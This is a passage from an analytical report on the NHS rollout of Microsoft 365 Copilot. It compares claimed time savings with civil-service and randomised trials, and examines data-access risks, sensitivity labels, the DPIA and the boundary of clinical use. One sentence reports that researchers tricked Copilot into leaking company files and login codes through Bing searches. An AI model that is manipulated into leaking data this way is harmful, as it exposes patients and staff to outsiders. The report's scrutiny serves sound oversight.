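Arab and colleagues suggest that AI could write discharge summaries, but a tool for that would need access to the patient's record. Copilot could help the doctors they observed with emails, rotas, teaching material and perhaps the wording of some letters. The study did not time these tasks separately, but they probably don't take up many minutes. The results may also not apply to more senior doctors. Nearly two thirds of those observed were in their first two years after medical school, and consultants, who were not part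 of the study, may well have more meetings and email.

For nurses on a ward, 43 minutes looks even less likely. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* cites an earlier study at a Welsh hospital trust, in which nurses spent 10.6% of their time on documentation. That is about 48 minutes of a 7.5-hour day, so Copilot would have to remove nearly all of it to save 43 minutes. The comparison is rough because the Welsh researchers counted some paperwork under other headings, such as handovers and clerical work, and the later study found a higher proportion. But much of what nurses write is about individual patients and belongs in the patients' records.

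A YouGov survey of NHS staff gives a rough check on the figure across different jobs. Healthcare Management's *Over a quarter of NHS staff spend a day a week* reports that just over a quarter of staff spend more than ten hours a week on administration. NHS Shared Business Services, which commissioned the survey, sells administrative services to NHS organisations. Saving 43 minutes a day adds up to about 3.6 hours over a five-day week. To save that much, someone with ten hours of administration would have to cut it by more than a third, and someone with five hours by almost three quarters. In the same survey, 92% of staff reported losing time each week to inefficient or duplicated processes. Copilot may help a nurse write emails, but it doesn't remove the need to enter the same information into two separate systems.

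## What other studies of Copilot have found

Several governments and researchers have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot and published their methods, and most found smaller time savings than the NHS's 43 minutes a day. Estimates from UK government trials range from about 12 to 26 minutes a day. In a large randomised trial that recorded what people did, staff with access to Copilot spent about 17 fewer minutes a day on email but just as long in meetings.

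### Surveys and diaries in the civil service

The best-known comparison is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 employees of 12 government organisations had Copilot licences. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey and chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

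The widely quoted figure is therefore correct, but it is self-reported, like the NHS one, and the experiment had no comparison group. Only about 36% of licence holders answered the survey, and people who had given up on Copilot had little reason to respond, which may have raised the average. On the other hand, anyone who saved two hours a day was counted as saving one, which lowered it. The report converts 26 minutes a day into 13 days a year, which implies about 225 working days a year. The NHS's figure of five weeks is based on 260.

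The NHS figure is 65% higher than the civil service figure. It is hard to see why NHS staff would save so much more time than civil servants, who mostly work at desks. The nominated success cases that Office Watch describes could explain much of the gap.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its 1,000 licences in more detail. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week in November 2024, it asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without Copilot. It received 300 usable diaries.

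The department then corrected for time spent on output that people did not use and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot, counting both as a loss. Suppose someone spends half an hour getting Copilot to make a picture, thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, and then leaves it out of the presentation. A simple survey might record a saving of an hour and a half, but the department would count a loss of half an hour.

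These corrections greatly reduced the average time saved on some tasks. The saving fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming, from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 0.8 hours to zero for making presentations. For drafting documents, it fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

We can estimate a daily saving by multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of times that task appears in the diaries. This gives roughly 55 minutes per person per working day before the corrections and 25 minutes after them. The calculation is rough because the published averages are rounded, but the corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey. The NHS's 43 minutes is between the corrected and uncorrected estimates. NHS England has not said whether it made similar corrections.

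According to Microsoft's usage data, the department's licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 38 minutes to reach the NHS figure.

Of the people who kept diaries, 72% were satisfied with the tool and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. But the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved made them more productive. Measuring productivity was not a main aim and the department collected little data on it, so the finding is weak evidence against a gain. Some people said they used the time for strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

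### Tasks that Copilot did well and badly

The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the work from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
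| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually slow or skilled participant could change the result in any row. Still, time alone is a poor measure, as the slides show. The Copilot group finished nearly eight minutes sooner, but its slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the other group's scored 5. Somebody would have to find and correct those mistakes, perhaps after the meeting.

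The Excel result also conflicts with the diaries, where people reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. They may have chosen easier tasks in their real work or not noticed that they were slower. NHS England expects staff to use Copilot to analyse service data, so trusts should check this use early. Summarising long reports looks like a safer place to start.

### Trials with a comparison group

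The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares users with non-users. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and covered 3,549 licences. The department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 similar staff without Copilot, then adjusted statistically for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

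The department's headline figure of 19 minutes is hard to compare with 43 minutes. Its estimates for searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) are each higher than 19, so the headline figure is probably an average across tasks, not a sum. The estimates for all eight tasks add up to about two and a half hours a day, which seems far too high and which the department did not claim.

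Staff with licences had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured their work before the trial. The department warns that its adjustments may not remove all the resulting bias from the comparison with non-users. Unlike NHS staff, those non-users did not yet have the free version of Copilot.

HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random rather than to volunteers. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or about an hour, after the tax authority adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. That is about 12 minutes a day, almost the same as the lower NHS figure of 4 hours a month. Participants still estimated their own savings, so random allocation did not remove every source of error. NHS trusts could easily allocate licences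 at random too, since most will have more staff than licences.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers an earlier trial, which the Australian government ran in 2024. This trial is less useful as a test of the NHS figure. Participants volunteered, and agencies started at different times, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations*. Some agencies ran their own evaluations instead of taking part in the central one.

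### What happened to email and meetings in 66 firms

The strongest evidence comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot. The researchers used activity records to measure how long each person spent in Outlook, Teams and Word, rather than asking people how much time they had saved.

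Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by about 1.3 hours. That reduction is averaged over everyone with access, including people who ignored the tool, so it is the most useful figure for an employer handing out licences.

The researchers estimated that regular users, who opened Copilot in more than half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. This happens to match the NHS figure of 43 minutes per working day, so that figure is possible for some people. But the researchers attributed the whole difference between the two groups to the regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

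A later version of the paper, from 2026, gives a lower figure. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of workers who used Copilot when they had access to it spent two fewer hours a week on email. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, which describes this version, puts the saving for everyone with access at 1.4 hours, or 12%.

Regular users saved this time while replying to about as many email conversations as before, and they were no slower to reply. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without opening Outlook, and spent about 50 minutes less on email outside working hours. A manager writing a report may value the uninterrupted time more than the minutes saved.

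Time in Teams meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in Teams more than anywhere else. Time in Word did not fall either. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, measured in days from start to finish rather than hours of work, but they did not complete more documents.

The researchers suggest that people can change how they handle their own email, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Increases at some firms may also have offset decreases at others in the average. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found that meeting time rose significantly at as many firms as it fell. If Copilot makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them.

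Meeting time also did not clearly change among workers whose close colleagues were more likely to have Copilot licences, though the experiment might have missed a small effect. An average of 37% of these workers' colleagues had a licence, slightly more than the 33% of trust staff whom the NHS agreement covers. Most participants had few colleagues with Copilot, so meetings might change once whole teams have it.

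The experiment is a limited test of the NHS claim because it could not detect every saving, such as the time someone no longer spends writing notes by hand after a meeting. It also took place during Copilot's first year, and two of the researchers, Dillon and Jaffe, worked for Microsoft. The company had an interest in a good result, but it probably did not want one that showed no change in meetings.

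The table puts the main results on the same scale, assuming a five-day week.

| Trial | Comparison group | Source of the figure | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government (Government Digital Service) | None | Users' estimates | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | None for the diaries | Diaries, after corrections | About 25 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Similar staff without Copilot | Survey answers | 19, probably an average across tasks |
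| Tax authority (Collab365 Spaces) | Random allocation | Users' estimates, after corrections | About 12 |
| 66 firms, everyone with access (Collab365 Spaces) | Random allocation | Activity records | About 17, email only |
| 66 firms, Copilot users (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*) | Random allocation | Activity records | About 24, email only |

### Evidence from hospitals

No randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot among hospital staff appears to have been published. The closest NHS studies are small. *Improving Time Efficiency in Discharge Documentation Using an AI Copilot Agent* (Wright, 2026) describes an audit of five patient cases at a psychiatric hospital in Aberdeen. Resident doctors timed themselves writing discharge documents by hand and then with a Copilot agent. Because they wrote each document by hand first, they already knew the case when they used Copilot, which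 makes the tool look faster than it would be in normal use.

*Evaluating Microsoft 365 Copilot for Mental Health Tribunal Report Generation* (Golchinheydari and Wong, 2026) scored reports that Copilot had drafted from patients' notes. Golchinheydari and Wong refined their prompt over several runs until it produced a good report. This is a sensible way to find out what Copilot can do, but few doctors would have time to do this on an ordinary working day.

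Better evidence exists for AI notetaking tools. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a 24-week randomised trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which one such tool, built for clinical notes, cut the time that 66 practitioners spent on documentation by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Copilot, a general office assistant that cannot search the patient record, seems unlikely to save clinicians twice as much.

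Reported time savings from Microsoft's notetaking tool were smaller when a study included a broader group of clinicians. Providence (2025), an American health system, reported that clinicians randomly assigned to use the tool spent 2.5 hours less on documentation each week. In a broader study, Providence (2026) found only a modest reduction. It said its earlier research had focused on a small group of clinicians who reported a high administrative burden. Those clinicians had more to gain from the tool than most of their colleagues.

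### Why people's estimates differ from measurements

The same thing may happen with Copilot as it spreads beyond volunteers. At the Department for Business and Trade, roughly one in three volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with fewer than one in five people given a licence at random. The diaries therefore came mostly from people who had asked for the tool. However, the randomly chosen people who did reply were about as satisfied as the volunteers, so keenness may matter less than expected.

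Forgetting to count checking time matters more for some tasks than for others. People reported that checking took less time with Copilot in about half of the diary entries for writing emails, but more time in 30% of the entries for slides.

Other time savings are lost to extra work. A manager who can get a summary in a minute may ask for summaries of ten reports that nobody would otherwise have read. Each summary seems to save half an hour, but the manager's day is no shorter. The summaries might still lead to a better decision, but that is a different benefit from saving time.

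Novelty, which may lead people to overrate a tool in its first few weeks, is a weaker explanation. The reduction in email at the 66 firms appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the experiment. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff twice. Scientists rated Copilot more useful the second time, and administrators' ratings stayed about the same.

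Measurements can be wrong too. Outlook's records do not show whether someone has moved part of the work to another program, or how tiring the work was. If Copilot makes a dull task easier but no faster, timing the task will not show the benefit, though a survey may. The self-reports are good evidence that many people like Copilot, but much weaker evidence of how many hours an employer gains.

### Different jobs, different savings

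Individual savings in the cross-government survey varied around the 26-minute average: 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third saved over half an hour a day. The Government Digital Service reported that average savings were similar in most professions, but that policy teams had trouble when sources disagreed or the wording needed nuance.

Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, write that human resources and commercial staff may benefit more because Copilot suits many of their tasks, while legal staff may find it less useful. Legal staff said in interviews that they could use Copilot only for simple tasks because every word of a legal text matters.

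All of these people work in offices, and the differences in the NHS are likely to be much larger. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences only to central office staff, not to jobcentre staff, whose nearest equivalents in a hospital would be ward nurses and receptionists. If a nurse spends two hours a week on email, a 12% cut would save about 14 minutes a week, or less than three minutes a day.

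Differences in time saved between jobs matter when a trust decides who gets its licences. If 1,000 secretaries and managers each save 40 minutes a day and 1,000 nurses each save four, the average is 22 minutes, which is far from the figure for either group. The trust would save more time by giving more licences to the office staff, even though giving them to nurses would be better publicity.

### Whether newer models change the picture

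Most of these trials tested early versions of Copilot on people who had barely learned to use it. Language models have improved a lot since 2024. The poor results for Excel and slides are probably the most out of date, because they came from mistakes that a better model can avoid.

Training may help as well. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot than those who had spent less. Formal courses made little difference. But people who already like a tool are more likely to practise with it, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in satisfaction came from the training.

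The newest large study covers a different product, GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. In weeks when engineers used the tool more, they completed more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) for the same amount of coding time. The gains grew more slowly at high levels of use. The study was not randomised, and all three authors work for Microsoft. But it compared each engineer's output across different weeks, so the results do not simply reflect better engineers using more AI.

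That is good evidence that AI can raise measured output in a job where output is easy to count. It is weaker evidence for a ward clerk, whose work depends on patients, phone calls and several separate computer systems. Better models will improve the emails Copilot writes, but shortening a meeting will still require colleagues to agree.

Better models also cannot explain why the NHS figure is so high, because the NHS pilot ran at about the same time as the civil service trials and its staff used much the same technology. Staff with today's Copilot may well save more time than civil servants did then, and some may save 43 minutes. But that is a forecast about a newer product, which none of these trials has tested on NHS office staff.

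## Which patient and staff records Copilot can reach

Copilot can use anything in a tenant that the user has permission to view. On the shared NHS.net Connect tenant, that can include other organisations' files. Copilot does not search patient record systems, but NHS staff keep a lot of information about patients and colleagues in ordinary documents and emails.

NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a guidance page for patients and staff, gives three examples of patient data that Copilot may use: emails about patients in Outlook, lists of people receiving care in Excel, and letters in Word, such as one from a consultant to a patient. NHS Digital's *NHSmail Office 365 Teams deployment* (2020) also lists medical images, copies of passport details and financial data among the data staff might store in the tenant. The tenant might also hold HR files, and incident reports if a trust keeps them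 in SharePoint.

Copilot may now bring up more patient data than Davenport expected. Davenport did not expect much, because NHS.net Connect does not use Microsoft 365 as a clinical system. Under Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *M365 Copilot pilot acceptable use policy*, staff were supposed to avoid sharing health information or anything that could identify a person. The current national policy, the *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), allows staff to use sensitive information for clinical administration, which presumably includes the patient letters that NHS England expects medical secretaries to draft.

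Using Copilot can also create new records. It works best in Teams meetings that have a transcript, so a team that discusses patients or a colleague's performance may end up with a full written record of a conversation that nobody used to write down. Under the national policy, it is good practice to tell participants and let them opt out.

Shared mailboxes are a large exception. According to the *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide*, Copilot works only with a user's own main mailbox, not with archive, group or shared ones. If a clinic's secretaries handle referrals in a shared mailbox, Copilot cannot search those emails, though it can still find an attachment saved to SharePoint.

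### How an old patient list can reach another trust

A public Teams site on NHS.net Connect, the shared tenant, is open to all of the service's more than 1.7 million users, rather than just the staff of one organisation as in most companies. *Private vs. Public settings in O365*, from NHSmail (the service's old name), warns that users across the platform can search and view the files on such a site.

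Suppose a physiotherapy manager at an NHS trust set up a Teams site in 2021 to help clear a waiting list. Staff from a neighbouring trust were helping, so the manager made the site public instead of adding them one at a time. Someone uploaded a spreadsheet with the names, NHS numbers and referral reasons of 340 patients. The project ended and the manager left, but the site stayed public with the spreadsheet still on it.

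In 2026 an analyst at a trust in Devon asks Copilot how other physiotherapy services have prioritised their waiting lists. Copilot searches everything the analyst has permission to view, including a Yorkshire site that holds a spreadsheet with patients' details. It can include those details in its answer, although the analyst was not looking for patient data.

There appears to be no public count of such files. New Teams sites are private by default, and the owner and local administrators get an alert if someone makes one public. But NHSmail's *Archived LA webinar session recordings* includes a June 2023 notice that there was still "quite a lot" of content that people had made public and left that way. Trusts may have fixed this since then.

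### Whether Copilot adds new access

NHS England says Copilot does not let anyone view anything new. Davenport writes that it processes no new data items and only adds a new way to find existing ones. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance for information governance professionals*, last edited in May 2026, accepts that Copilot may "highlight existing issues", including access that people should not have or did not know they had.

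This is correct about permissions, since the analyst in Devon could have found the spreadsheet years ago with an ordinary search. But hardly anyone would have typed the right words and then opened a stranger's file. Copilot searches for and opens files for people who are asking about something else, so a mistake that did no harm for five years can start to matter.

The size of the rollout makes this more likely. If 505,000 people each made one request per working day, and only one request in 100,000 turned up a file like the spreadsheet, that would still be about five a day. (The rate is invented, but one request a day is close to what the Department for Business and Trade recorded.)

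Davenport notes that Copilot may also link personal datasets to improve an answer. A manager might have legitimate access to a rota, meeting notes and two years of emails, but would rarely have put them together. With Copilot, the manager can ask for a summary of everything about one member of staff, which creates a new profile from sources that were already available.

Better searching also finds mistakes that a trust can then correct. NHS England asks staff to report any data they should not be able to see, but this works only if the analyst recognises the problem and reports it, and the report reaches the trust in Yorkshire.

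### Permissions

Permissions are the most important control, and NHS England makes each organisation responsible for limiting staff to the information their jobs require.

A common weakness in access control is that staff keep old permissions when they change jobs. Davenport describes a new process that gives people a new account when they move to a different organisation, so they lose their old permissions. The process does not appear to cover moves within one organisation. If someone moves from HR to procurement at the same trust and keeps the same account, a manager or administrator has to remember to remove their access to HR files.

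### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document or email that controls which people and software may open it. NHS.net Connect has four main labels, and only one is meant to block Copilot.

| Label | What it is for | Blocks Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Material that is neither sensitive nor a business record | No |
| Corporate | Business processes such as finance and communications | No |
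| Official | Personal or business-sensitive data | No |
| Official Sensitive | Sensitive personal data, shared only for a specific business need | Yes |

The difference between the last two labels is easy to miss. A secretary who marks a patient's letter "Official" has followed the label's description, since the letter contains personal data, but Copilot can still read it. Copilot may also be able to read a document labelled "Official Sensitive" if it is attached to an email without that label.

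The bigger weakness is that people have to apply the labels by hand. NHSmail's May 2024 *Sensitivity Labels Overview* describes them as optional and rules out automatic labelling. Organisations must now join the labelling scheme before they get Copilot, but joining only makes the labels available. Older files, such as a spreadsheet from 2021, are likely to stay unlabelled, particularly if their owners have left.

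### Data loss prevention rules

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive content, such as NHS numbers, passport numbers and bank card numbers, and respond when someone shares it. If a member of staff shares a SharePoint file containing NHS numbers with an outsider, the rule restricts the outsider's access. If the recipient is inside the organisation, the rule only sends the user a warning.

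On the shared tenant, "inside" the organisation probably means anyone on NHS.net Connect, as it already does for the "Everyone in my organisation" sharing option. A trust in Yorkshire could therefore share its patient list with a trust in Devon and receive only a warning.

Most of the rules in Davenport's DPIA apply to sharing and would not stop Copilot from reading a file that the user can already open. The exception is the rule that enforces the "Official Sensitive" block. Microsoft (2025) announced another rule to stop Copilot from using sensitive data in prompts, with general release due to begin in late March 2026. NHS England does not appear to have said whether it will use this rule. A strict version could be a nuisance, because a secretary drafting a patient's letter may have good reason to include the NHS number.

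### The fault that exposed confidential emails to Copilot

Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot read and summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, even where an organisation had data loss prevention rules to stop it. Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January 2026 and began to release a fix in early February.

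ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* places the fault in the "work tab" of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where users ask about their own work data. Many reports called the affected product Copilot Chat, which is also the name of the free NHS tool. That tool cannot search emails by itself, so it was probably not affected.

A notice about the fault appeared on an NHS England support dashboard, according to BBC reporting cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). The NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot had processed stayed with the people who wrote them, and that no patient data had been exposed. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

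The NHS's account is plausible. Drafts and sent emails are in the writer's own mailbox, so Copilot was summarising them for someone who could already read them. Copilot could still have processed patient data, because a doctor's sent emails may well mention patients. No figure appears to be available for how many NHS users were affected.

The fault is still a reason to rely less on labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) argues that Microsoft should have caught it, since confidential emails normally end up in Sent Items and that folder is easy to test. Permissions kept working throughout, but if a trust had marked a file "Official Sensitive" and left it on a public site, a similar fault affecting files could have exposed it to users in other organisations.

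### Retention and audit

NHS.net Connect keeps Copilot prompts and answers for 180 days in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to NHSmail's *M365 Copilot Admin FAQs*, an organisation can retrieve them through a forensic request, the service's process for investigations.

This is useful when a trust already suspects a particular person, but much less useful for discovering that something has gone wrong. Prompts and answers are also subject to a 180-day limit. If the analyst in Devon saw the patient list in March and one of the patients complained in November, the prompt and answer would normally have been deleted. The spreadsheet would still exist, because the limit does not apply to the files Copilot reads.

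Deleting old files on time would prevent many of these problems. NHS England tells organisations to review or delete records that are past their retention period, and to regularly audit permissions, retention and Copilot use. A trust that deleted its waiting-list spreadsheet when the project ended would no longer have to manage the file's label or its site's settings.

### The five risks in the DPIA

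Davenport rates five risks, first without any measures against them and then with those measures in place.

| Risk | Likelihood of harm | Impact | Initial rating | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak permissions let users see data they should not | Reasonable possibility | Some | Medium | Low |
| Unauthorised access leads to a data breach | Reasonable possibility | Some | Medium | Low |
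| Users misuse data after a breach | Remote | Minimal | Low | Low |
| People keep permissions after they move or leave | Reasonable possibility | Some | Medium | Low |
| Web searches send data outside the UK or EU | More likely than not | Some | Medium | "TBC" |

The low ratings look optimistic. For the first two risks, the measures include the acceptable use policy, training and local checks of privacy settings, which all depend on busy people following the rules and doing the checks. NHS England's head of collaboration services approved these measures in October 2024 for the pilot, which had far fewer users than Copilot has now.

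The low rating for the fourth risk relied on the new accounts for people who change organisations. When Davenport wrote in July 2025, the first accounts were not due to move to the new system until late August, and most would follow from the end of September. The rating described what NHS England expected to achieve, and no later check of the result has been found.

The impact ratings are also averages, so "some impact" is too mild for some leaks. A leaked list of patients who need physiotherapy might cause embarrassment, but a list from a sexual health clinic or a domestic abuse service could put someone in danger.

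For the fifth risk, the DPIA proposes only to "evaluate" the decision to keep web search on. It marks both the effect of this measure and the remaining risk "TBC", and a comment left in the published document reads "Pending decision".

No later version of the DPIA was found. The download page for NHS England's *M365 Copilot Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) was last updated on 5 September 2025, nine months before the national agreement. NHS England may have made the decision about web search without publishing it. It has since issued a *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* (2026) for organisations to adapt. Trusts are supposed to write their own assessments, so some may have dealt with web search locally.

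### What a web search can reveal

The queries that Copilot sends to Bing can include personal data from the prompt, and Davenport warns that NHS England cannot control where Bing processes them. The rest of the service stores content in Microsoft's UK data centres.

According to a separate DPIA for the free Copilot Chat, which Davenport reviewed in October 2025, the tool sends a few keywords instead of the whole prompt, unless the prompt is very short. It does not send entire files or anything that identifies the user or tenant, and it shows the user the exact query with the answer. The paid assistant probably handles queries in much the same way, but the main DPIA does not give these details.

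These safeguards protect staff better than patients. If a secretary types only a patient's name and town, the prompt may be short enough for Copilot Chat to send all of it to Bing. Bing would receive the patient's name but not the secretary's identity, and the secretary would see the query only after it had been sent. Users can avoid this by leaving names out of any prompt that might need a web search.

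On 17 June 2026, nine days after NHS England announced the rollout, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that researchers had found a weakness involving web search that exposed company files and login codes. This is more serious than the email fault because the information can reach an outsider. Strict permissions should limit the damage by restricting what each user, and therefore Copilot, can view.

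### Who is responsible in law

Data protection law distinguishes between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's instructions. Copilot did not change the existing arrangement on NHS.net Connect:

- NHS England is the controller for how the service is set up and provided.
- Each organisation is the controller for the data it enters.
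- Accenture, which helps to run the service, is a processor for NHS England.
- Microsoft is a sub-processor, one step further down.

The DPIA describes NHS England and the organisations as joint controllers "for their respective roles". In the example, the Yorkshire trust would be responsible for leaving its patient list on a public site, and NHS England for a system in which "public" sites are open to every organisation on the service. The Devon trust would probably become responsible too if its analyst saved or used the list.

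Microsoft is an independent data controller for the searches Copilot Chat sends to Bing. It decides how to handle those queries under its own terms, so the NHS has less control over them than over prompts that stay in the tenant.

According to NHS England's guidance, the lawful basis for using Copilot is usually the same as for the underlying task. This is likely to be the organisation's public task for appointment reminders, with a further condition for health data, the employment contract for a summary of someone's terms of employment, and a legal obligation for salary reports needed for tax. None of these depends on consent, so a trust does not normally need a patient's agreement before a secretary uses Copilot to write them a letter.

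### What patients can refuse and what they must be told

The national data opt-out lets patients in England stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning in many cases. It does not let them opt out of Copilot, because it applies to the purpose for which an organisation uses the data, and staff can use Copilot for many purposes.

The national data opt-out can still affect what staff do with Copilot. For example, a research team may have legal approval, known as section 251 support, to use confidential patient information without consent. If the opt-out applies to the project, the team must make sure that Copilot does not use data about people who have opted out when it summarises the results. The safest way is probably to remove those people's data from the file first, because Copilot might not follow an instruction to ignore it. The opt-out would not stop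 a hospital from using Copilot to write to the same people about their appointments.

Under data protection law, patients can still ask for a copy of the information an organisation holds about them, which may include Copilot prompts and answers it has not yet deleted. They can also object to processing that relies on the public task basis, but the organisation can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

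Organisations should update their privacy notices if they use Copilot with personal data. NHS England supplies wording for these notices, including a list of uses and a statement that Copilot is never used to make decisions about patients' care. It also asks organisations to consider using posters, emails and leaflets. A patient can therefore learn that a trust uses Copilot, but will not normally find out whether Copilot has processed a particular letter about them.

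NHS England promises patients more than it asks of organisations. In its guidance for patients, it says organisations "will look at" what they hold in Microsoft 365 before they start using Copilot, and will move anything Copilot should not access. In the guidance for data protection staff, on the same page, it only "encouraged" organisations to assess what they hold. A trust that ignored this advice would have skipped a check that its patients had been told would happen.

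## Where office work ends and clinical use begins

NHS England forbids staff to use Copilot for clinical decisions but allows it for the related paperwork. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance* rules out diagnosis, treatment decisions, interpreting health and care data, and determining care pathways (the series of tests and treatments a patient goes through). The same paragraph permits "clinical administration".

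The current version of the national *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy*, from February 2026, applies a slightly different test. It bans clinical decisions and "any activity requiring clinical judgement". It too allows clinical administration, but does not define the term.

Under the rule, a doctor can ask Copilot to tidy up a rota but not which antibiotic to prescribe. Using it to write a letter to a GP about a patient's medicines is harder to classify. The letter records decisions a doctor has already made, but somebody still has to choose what to include.

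### How the rule loosened

During the pilot, Sherwood Forest Hospitals told staff in its published policy, "Do not use M365 Copilot in clinical scenarios". Before accepting a licence, staff had to promise not to let Copilot's output inform or guide clinical decisions. The policy described office work as the focus of the pilot's "initial phase", which left room for a later change.

The rule became stricter before it became looser.

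| Version | Clinical use | Patients' health information |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (undated) | No output to inform or guide clinical decisions | Avoid sharing it with Copilot |
| July 2025 | No output "in any clinical context" | Do not enter it |
| February 2026 | No clinical decisions, and nothing that needs clinical judgement | Allowed for clinical administration |

The July 2025 version also banned using Copilot for "informing or supporting" clinical decisions and for direct patient care. The February text contains neither phrase, and it omits an older rule against using output about a person for anything that could have a legal or material effect on them. NHS England probably had to drop some of this, because the July wording left little room for a secretary to draft a letter to a patient with Copilot. Four months after the February change, NHS England announced that secretaries would use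 it to draft patient letters.

The changes left staff with conflicting instructions. The *M365 Copilot FAQs* still carried the July 2025 wording in May 2026. Flashman's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* quotes a patient safety manager who asked their trust what was allowed and was told that no patient or staff data should "ever be included in Copilot", although almost all of the manager's work involves such data. The trust's answer was close to the July 2025 policy, but it would now rule out using Copilot for patient letters. A trust can still keep such a rule because local policies override the national one.

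The older wording still applies to agents. The *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* bans them from any clinical context. A medical secretary may therefore ask Copilot in Word to draft a patient's letter, but may not build an agent to do it.

### Patient letters, discharge and beds

In June 2026 NHS England listed patient letters, discharge processes, bed management and service data analysis among the expected uses. Each includes some tasks that look like office work and others that need clinical judgement. The division below is one reading of the rule, not an official list.

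| Area | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient letters | Turning a consultant's notes into a letter | Adding advice that the consultant did not give |
| Discharge | Listing patients who still need transport or paperwork | Judging who is well enough to go home |
| Bed management | Counting empty beds for the morning report | Choosing which patient to move |
| Service data | Charting waiting times by month | Working out what a patient's test results mean |

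Sometimes the same prompt could count as either office work or clinical use. Suppose a ward clerk keeps a spreadsheet of patients, with one column for expected discharge dates and another for comments, and asks Copilot, "Who can go home today?" The clerk sees a list of names whether Copilot uses only the dates or the comments as well. Using the dates repeats a judgement that a doctor or nurse has already made, but adding a patient because of comments such as "walking better, temp down" is a new clinical judgement.

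The ban on interpreting data is also unclear. Davenport wrote in July 2025 that Copilot could not be relied upon to interpret "clinical data". The current guidance uses the broader term "health and care data", which, read literally, could include a ward's discharge figures. NHS England is very unlikely to mean that, since it expects ward clerks to analyse service data.

Some documents are hard to call administrative. For example, Golchinheydari and Wong had Copilot draft mental health tribunal reports, in which a psychiatrist has to give a professional opinion.

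### A clinic letter with the wrong dose

Suppose a cardiologist sees a 71-year-old woman with heart failure who has been feeling dizzy, and cuts her dose of bisoprolol, a heart drug, from 5 mg to 2.5 mg a day. The notes also mention that she came out in hives last month after taking penicillin, a reaction nobody had recorded before. A medical secretary pastes the notes into Word and asks Copilot for a letter to the GP, with a copy to the patient.

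The draft reads well, but it gives the dose as 5 mg and leaves out the allergy. (The figure of 5 mg does appear in the notes, as the old dose, so it looks right at a glance.)

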